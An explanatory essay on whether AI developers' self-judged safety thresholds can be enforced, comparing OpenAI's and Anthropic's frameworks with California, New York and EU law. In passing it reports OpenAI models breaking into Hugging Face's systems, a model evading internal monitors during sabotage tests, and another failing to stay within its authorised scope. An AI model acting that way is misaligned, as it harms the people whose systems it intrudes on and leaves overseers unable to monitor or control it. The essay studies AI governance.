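# Enforceability of AI agreements whose thresholds are judged by the developer

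## Thresholds judged by the developer, and what it takes to enforce them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have promised to take precautions if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. These policies, called safety frameworks, set out a developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. The core of a framework is usually an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or delay its work. The threshold is the level of capability or risk that changes what the company must do. The trigger is the event that activates the duty, usually a finding that a model has reached the threshold.

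The company that owes the duty generally decides for itself whether the threshold has been met, which makes the threshold self-judged. Trade negotiators and bank supervisors faced this problem long before AI developers did. Whether anyone can hold a company to such a promise depends on details that are easy to miss when reading it.

### One promise and seven questions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity the instruction is blunt. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it is to "halt further development". Few sentences in any company's policy look firmer. Seven questions test how firm it is:

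1. What is the threshold?
2. Who measures the model against it?
3. Who decides that the model has reached it?
4. What duty follows?
5. Who may demand that the developer perform the duty?
6. What does a breach cost?
7. Who can amend the text?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI describes what the model must be able to do but gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

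OpenAI tests its own models against the thresholds. It runs automated evaluations and decides beforehand which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the framework does not list those scores. Slower studies with human experts can follow. Outside evaluators take part only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

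High scores do not determine the finding either, because it rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members, makes all final decisions and may decide without the group. The board, which can reverse those decisions, is the only body in the process that does not answer to the chief executive, but it is still part of the developer.

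The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard it considers good enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI judges whether they do. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and itself judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

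OpenAI gives no outsider the right to demand that it keep its commitments. Employees can report a suspected violation, and if an investigation confirms it, the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The framework contains no fines, forfeited deposits or automatic consequences. A breach therefore exposes OpenAI only to reputational harm and whatever consequences the law separately imposes.

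OpenAI keeps amendment power, the right to change a commitment after making it. It calls the framework a "living document", and proposed changes go to the advisory group and then through the usual process to the chief executive. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

None of these answers ruins the promise on its own. If the developer measured the model and made the finding but could not amend the text, outsiders could compare a doubtful finding with the fixed wording. If the developer could amend the text but someone else made the finding, it would have to weaken the rule openly, and everyone could see why. When the developer holds nearly all of these roles, it can avoid the halt without breaching the agreement by finding that the model falls short of the threshold, finding that its safeguards suffice, or rewriting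 the rule. The company is then promising only to stop when it thinks it should, which a company with no policy would presumably also do.

This overstates things a little, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold. It was reacting partly to Astra and partly to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.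 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI said it was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

So a self-judging developer did make a finding against its own commercial interest, and by its own account the delays were costly. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to "halt further development", since smaller-scale training went on through August under the stricter controls. The duty may not have begun, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule the threshold out, or it may have already ended, because OpenAI had by then specified stricter controls. The text allows either reading and OpenAI chooses between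 them, so an outsider cannot show whether the company kept its promise. Its judgement that the safeguards sufficed was also open to argument. On release day, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks.

The later changes added checks but left the decision with the developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before each stage of development and deployment, and said the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the oversight of a board committee.

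### What "enforceable" means

A commitment is enforceable when outsiders can detect a breach, they can prove it to someone with authority to act, and the developer would lose more by breaching than by complying. Any of these three conditions can fail on its own, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

Detection depends mostly on information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies disclose facts before a large training run, including the expected dates and computing power, the capability they predict, whether the model will approach a threshold, and which outside bodies will test it and for how long. Outsiders could later compare the forecast with what happened. A mismatch would prompt questions, but it would not give anyone the power to compel an answer.

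Proving that a model crossed a threshold requires a judge, regulator or arbitrator who can issue binding orders, and evidence that they can use. An engineer at the company may be quite sure that the model crossed it, but if the chief executive disagreed, the engineer may have only a personal opinion to offer a court.

The role of cost is easiest to see in a simple inequality. Let $G$ be what the developer gains by ignoring the duty, for instance the revenue that a delay would have lost it. Let $p$ be the chance that someone detects the breach, $q$ the chance that someone then proves it, $L$ the penalty after proof, and $R$ the damage to reputation, which needs detection but no proof. A developer that cares only about money complies when

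$$p\,(qL + R) > G.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs \$1 billion, a violation has a 50% chance of being detected and, if detected, a 20% chance of being proved, and reputation has no effect. The penalty then has to exceed \$10 billion. Bigger fines do not help if $q$, the chance of proof, is close to zero. A fully self-judged threshold pushes $q$ towards zero, because almost the only thing left to prove is that the developer did not believe its own finding. Developers care about more than money, so the inequality describes only the hard case.

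Contract theory, the part of economics that studies how people write agreements, describes this problem by distinguishing observable facts from verifiable ones. Observable facts are those the parties to the agreement can see. Fewer facts are verifiable, meaning that someone can establish them before a court or another third party. Suppose a restaurant agrees to pay a grower extra for tomatoes that taste good. The chef and the grower can both tell by tasting one. But if they go to court six months later, the tomatoes are gone, and each side has a reason to misremember how they tasted. A careful contract therefore ties the extra payment to a sugar reading taken at delivery, which the judge can check, even though a sweet tomato can still taste dull.

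The restaurant can also respond without going to court, by buying its tomatoes elsewhere next year. Repeated dealing can support a promise based on facts that both sides can observe, even if those facts cannot support a lawsuit, and a public pledge depends on something similar. But governments and the public often cannot check an AI model the way a restaurant can taste a tomato. The developer holds the model, the test results and the knowledge of how hard anyone tried to bring out the model's abilities, so the people the promise is meant to protect may not even be able to observe that a threshold has been crossed.

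A proxy trigger is an easily observed quantity or event that stands in for the capability itself. The usual candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Some of the experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others objected that developers can game them and that they soon stop working. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. The experts also did not agree on what companies should do after breaching a threshold, so verifiable triggers would not settle what a developer is obliged to do.

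### Four forms of commitment

The same if-then sentence can appear in four kinds of document, and the kind of document largely determines who may demand performance.

The most common type of commitment with thresholds judged by the developer is a company's own policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company writes, applies and revises the policy, and has no obligation to any particular party to follow it. In a joint public pledge, several companies make the same promise, usually with governments as witnesses. A company that falls short can look worse than the others, but the pledge creates no court to enforce it and no penalty for breaking it.

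A contract between firms is different because the other side can sue. The best-known case in AI is the term in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI that depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Such a contract protects only its parties, who may waive the condition, renegotiate it or settle quietly, whatever the public would have preferred.

The last form is a statute that refers to the company's own policy. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so the state can now require a developer to follow a text that the developer wrote. What the state can enforce then depends largely on what the developer includes. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as including internal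 practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The legal weight of a promise to halt may therefore depend on which document contains it.

### From Seoul to the common pattern

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made them an industry norm. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's archive of AI governance documents includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

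The signatories committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, assessing whether their models had breached them, and publishing a safety framework. They would continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The words "if they assess" leave that judgment to the companies. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. Home governments were to have input into the thresholds "as appropriate". Companies could change their approach later if they explained why, and could withhold information that was too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish. The text ends by stating that it "should be possible to assess" whether a breach has occurred, but does not specify who should be able to do so.

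At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. With shared thresholds, developers would no longer have decided one of the seven answers themselves.

By the end of 2025, nine of the twelve published policies in METR's comparison contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. All twelve companies included some provision on accountability and provided for updating the policy. METR counted elements regardless of their strength. NVIDIA, for example, is among the eight because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The counts are also dated, since they include version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

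Developers' commitments differ more in wording than in structure. Google DeepMind considers a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds acceptable for further development or deployment if, among other conditions, "we assess" that mitigations have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. Microsoft will pause over a risk "we cannot sufficiently mitigate". Two smaller developers used numerical thresholds. Magic committed to building a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry queries. These thresholds are closer to verifiable, but xAI's test is internal, a coding score is poor evidence of weapons risk, and Magic kept the right to raise its threshold with its board's approval.

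There are four main views on how to handle thresholds judged by the developer. The first is that the developer should keep making the judgement, because it knows its models best and the science is moving too fast for outsiders to fix the terms. The second is that developers should keep writing their own thresholds but be legally required to follow them. The third is that an independent assessor should examine the developer's results or conduct, and either make the finding or at least check it. The fourth is that agreements should rely as little as possible on anyone's finding, and should use outside triggers together with escalation rules fixed in advance. When a warning sign appears, these rules determine what happens next and who decides.

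## The case for leaving the judgement with the developer

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and made the case for it at length in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the company's promise to pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change on the day Anthropic released the new policy. He is defending his employer, but he also describes firsthand how a threshold that the company judges for itself affects the people who have to apply it, and some of his account is unflattering.

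### Why the terms are hard to fix in advance

In the 2024 essay, Karnofsky works through a commitment about models that could coach someone without expert training through making a chemical or biological weapon. The convincing test would be to recruit determined people with no relevant background, give some of them the model, and see whether they build and release a weapon more often than a control group does, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can run a laboratory study with a harmless stand-in pathogen, but it is slow and expensive. Most testers therefore ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is a much easier task than coaching a novice through making a weapon. A model that fails is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Scores can also mislead, since a model may do badly because the testers prompted it badly, or well because it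 has memorised similar questions.

Writing this threshold into a contract would mean picking one of these tests. A quiz would trigger the duty for models that cannot help anybody build anything, while the full experiment would never trigger it. The alternative is for someone to weigh a body of imperfect evidence. The developer has the best claim to that job because it holds the model, knows what went into the training data, and employs the people who are best at getting the model to perform. Karnofsky made a similar assumption about safeguards when he first promoted these policies. He thought companies "knew better than I did what was achievable" and would object to anything that was not.

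Anthropic has several times committed to a detail early and later regretted it. Its first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later the company turned that trigger into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it had decided that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not warrant the safeguards. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led staff to repeat tests when they could have been improving them. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold, because the science could not support a precise number. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists these changes. A partner or regulator able to enforce the 2023 text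 could have made Anthropic spend heavily on safeguards it no longer thought were warranted. However, the claim that the old trigger was a mistake rests only on Anthropic's own judgement.

These arguments do not justify leaving the judgement with developers permanently. In his Carnegie Endowment essay, Karnofsky presented voluntary commitments as prototypes for a system that regulators might later enforce.

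### When a finding costs too much

Karnofsky's later argument draws on a year of trying to make the old policy work. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and most people understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by states. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something close to it.

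Finding that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been ruinous, and Anthropic's own staff had to decide whether it had. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare the safeguards on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. But the evidence left plenty of room for judgement. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it included a survey of Anthropic's staff.

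Attaching tougher consequences to a self-judged threshold can make the developer's findings less honest. In the inequality $p(qL + R) > G$, $G$ is what the developer gains by ignoring its duty. When the developer makes the finding, the easiest way to ignore the duty is never to find that it has begun. A harsher duty raises $G$ without raising $q$, the chance that anyone can prove the breach. Karnofsky's remedy is to let a company report a high risk without automatically shutting itself down. One could accept his account of the pressure on developers and draw the opposite conclusion, that somebody else should make the finding.

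Karnofsky has a further reason for not wanting the finding to trigger a pause. A developer may spend years in what he calls the "grey zone", where it can't make a good case that a risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that if a developer stopped work in the grey zone, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

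Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Karnofsky goes further. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he rejects the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down if the others did too.

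He thinks looser promises still have value. The old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help), and he believes this would not have happened otherwise. The work required dozens of compatible decisions across the company, and a public goal gave people a reason to cooperate. The distant goal of state-proof security did not have this effect, because it left staff choosing between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements. He concludes that a target works when it is ambitious but achievable, and that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews are enough to enforce it. Those sanctions all come from inside the company or from its reputation, so the theory works best where people at the company already care about the target.

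### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, has no such promise. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the promise was never absolute. The first version had an escape clause that covered only an "extreme emergency", and from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken the protections already in place.

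The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-resourced team create new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers about them. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security near RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level thieves. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

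Two kinds of document now serve much of the purpose of the old thresholds. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could match everything the participants in its bug bounty could find in the way of jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run that spring and summer.

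Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it must set out its evidence, state whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover all its public models and any internal models that it determines pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether work continues.

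Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its most important threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, and a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" elsewhere in the policy. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July the threshold could be met in either of two ways. Anthropic considers it met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely.

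Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly multiples compound. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined yearly gain is $3 \times 3 = 9$ times, and doubling the rate makes it $9^2 = 81$ times. Anthropic would not count this second route as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That difficulty supports Karnofsky's point about the science, and it also led the company to redefine its central trigger in April and again in July, while it was building the models the trigger applies to.

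### Who decides that each condition holds

Appendix A of the policy contains what Anthropic calls competitor-contingent commitments, which depend on what other developers are doing. They are the closest remaining commitments to the old promise to pause. The table lists them alongside the conditions for outside review and for approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance.

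| Condition in version 3.4 | Who decides that it holds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic | It must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay if necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Anthropic | It must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
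| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| A Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and the public version omits information that matters | Anthropic judges the capability; the officer, chief executive, board or Trust can judge the omission | At least one outside reviewer sees the full report and comments publicly |
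| The Trust asks for a review | The Trust | Outside review, public or private |
| Comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | The policy names nobody | The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report |

The Trust has had the right to request a review and the power to approve the reviewers only since April 2026. Its request is the only trigger in the table that management cannot block by making a different finding. Even then, the company makes the decision after receiving the reviewer's comments.

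Anthropic must delay if it is alone in the lead, or if every close competitor has strong protections. Neither duty applies if one close competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. It may then proceed as long as it explains itself in a Risk Report, with the extra approvals if its argument relies heavily on the comparison. Since April the appendix has also included an assurance that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

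### Developers that ruled against themselves

The best evidence for trusting developers is that they have sometimes applied their own thresholds even when doing so burdened them. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the clearest case, because the company acted while unsure whether the threshold had been reached, and before SB 53 became law. Karnofsky describes the burden as mostly effort and friction. Engineers had to build classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges, into the company's systems and keep them cheap to run. Customers complained about false alarms and asked for exemptions. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth it.

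Anthropic still released the model, Claude Opus 4, so the case shows a developer taking on the burden of safeguards but not giving up a launch. Shortly before the release, on 14 May 2025, the company had also changed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the people it had to stop, arguing that theft by a few employees added little to the risks. Karnofsky calls the lower standard achievable but not very ambitious. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the release also broke an earlier promise about ASL-4. That March, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance.

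In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The rating called for stronger safeguards but did not stop the launch. Critics later disputed that OpenAI had fully applied those safeguards.

OpenAI gave up more over the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra, counting the August training pauses that led up to it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. But OpenAI was by then under heavy pressure from the Hugging Face break-in, and it is hard to say how much restraint it would have shown otherwise.

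OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a public release planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is alarming, but it is separate from the High and Critical thresholds, which concern what a model is able to do. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI was cautious than that a threshold constrained it.

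Anthropic did something similar in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) quotes him on "costly delays". Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it risked disappointing new shareholders, though public alarm about AI was also high. Amodei described the six-week training delay as proactive and said that no safety or security risk had prompted it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act.

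In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this kind. The rest of the year went somewhat better than he expected, as companies slowed down for weeks at a time, and in Astra's case a written threshold was part of the reason. Still, the findings that developers made with the least outside pressure required them to add safeguards rather than delay. The public record is also selective, because outsiders hear about the findings that developers announce but cannot count the times a developer looked at similar evidence and decided that its model fell short of the threshold.

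### A duty the developer can decline

Critics of the new policy object first to the change itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new text's fundamental design principle is flexibility. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that loosening a promise is wrong.

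Williams and Freund agree with him, with reservations. If Anthropic was never going to pause, they would rather it admitted this than kept the promise and then argued that the escape clause applied. But they point out that breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and justifies going ahead will not cause the same alarm. They suggest promises that Anthropic could make without conditions, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

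The harder objection concerns the remaining duty to delay. The duty applies only if Anthropic judges that its model is highly capable and that no competitor will soon have one like it. Suppose Anthropic has a model that might be highly capable, and a rival announces something impressive. Anthropic can reasonably conclude that it no longer has clear evidence of a lead, which ends the duty. Or it can conclude that progress has not quite doubled, in which case the duty may never have begun. It would not have to lie, because the evidence on both points will usually be mixed in a close race. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

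It then matters whether doubt triggers a duty or lifts it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out the danger, and under its policy at the time that was enough to require the safeguards. Under Appendix A it has to delay only if it is sure of its lead, so doubt now releases it from the duty. Karnofsky's arguments about immature science and careless rivals explain why a developer would want that default. He does not show that the same default is necessary for lighter duties, such as calling in an outside reviewer, which would barely reduce Anthropic's lead if the worry turned out to be unfounded.

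## The case for a legal duty to follow one's own thresholds

Anthropic needed no one else's permission to drop its promise to pause. Some legislators think the state can make such promises firmer without learning how to measure dangerous capabilities. It can require each large developer to publish its thresholds, follow them and tell the truth about them. The developer still chooses the thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them, but a public official can sue it for ignoring its own rules.

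California and New York have both passed laws of this kind. The European Union also lets developers set their own thresholds, but gives its regulator more power to disagree with them.

### Why leave the thresholds to developers

California's legislature first passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought regulation had to "keep pace with the technology itself". Its successor, SB 53, is far narrower. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic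 risks.

The main attraction of legally binding developers to their own thresholds is that the rules can change as fast as the science does. If a California statute had contained Anthropic's 2023 trigger for self-copying models, the state would have needed another statute to remove it a year later. Under SB 53, a company that revises a threshold publishes the new text and explains the change.

Supporters also want to stop companies from abandoning their promises when competition gets harder. Anthropic backed the bill and warned, in a letter the committee quotes, that without a law developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes. It also said the bill would create a level playing field. This is only partly right, because the law holds each company to its own framework, so a company with a strict framework has more obligations than a rival with a loose one.

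The last reason is that the duty would add little cost. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and the state would not have to write technical standards or run its own tests. Anthropic already had a policy, so the law would cost it little in any case. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a \$1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. But the complaints the committee quotes are mostly about reporting, trade secrets, penalties and which companies the bill covers, and none is about having to follow one's own framework.

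### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the statute's civil penalties apply only to the large ones.

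A framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

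The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it assesses models against them
- the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- its security for unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its own models internally

The legislature did not require developers to set any particular threshold or to promise to stop at one, so a framework with no conditions for halting development can still comply.

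The statute's most important requirement is that developers "comply with" their own protocols. The committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53*, describes an earlier draft that required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol. The enacted version adds an express duty to comply with the protocol and makes failure to do so a violation. If a company promises to run a certain test before every release and skips it, the Attorney General can sue without showing that the model was dangerous.

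SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers from making them about compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A company could therefore break the law by announcing that a new model is below its threshold for biological weapons when its own scientists had concluded the opposite and management had no good reason to disagree. But if the evidence was mixed and the company made a defensible judgement that later turned out to be wrong, the exception protects it.

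A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. It does not need anyone's approval for the change, and the public may learn of a weaker threshold only after the company has started using it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to \$1 million each. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Recall that a developer that cares only about money complies when $p(qL+R)>G$. If a delay would cost it \$1 billion, and the state is certain both to detect a breach and to prove it, then $p=q=1$ and a single violation leaves

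$$R > \$1{,}000\text{ million} - \$1\text{ million} = \$999\text{ million}.$$

The fine under SB 53 is negligible, so almost all of the deterrence has to come from damage to the company's reputation. A court judgment might add to that damage, since it is harder to dismiss than a critic's complaint. The law's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, so a developer could pay and keep doing what it was fined for. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

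The law does more to help the state discover breaches. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. However, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so these do not cover the outside testers a company hires.

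### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

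The remaining differences between New York's law and California's are small but useful. New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description. New York's Attorney General could therefore argue that a sufficiently vague framework is itself a violation. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing body, the office cannot refuse it because a threshold is too weak.

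The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with it. By default, the Act treats a model as posing systemic, or large-scale, risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that signs the safety and security chapter must have a "state-of-the-art" framework. The company defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. It must do all this at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

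The company assesses its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think something has gone wrong. It must assess whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether it followed the framework, and record any failures to follow it. Each update comes with a changelog explaining what changed and why. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the new text.

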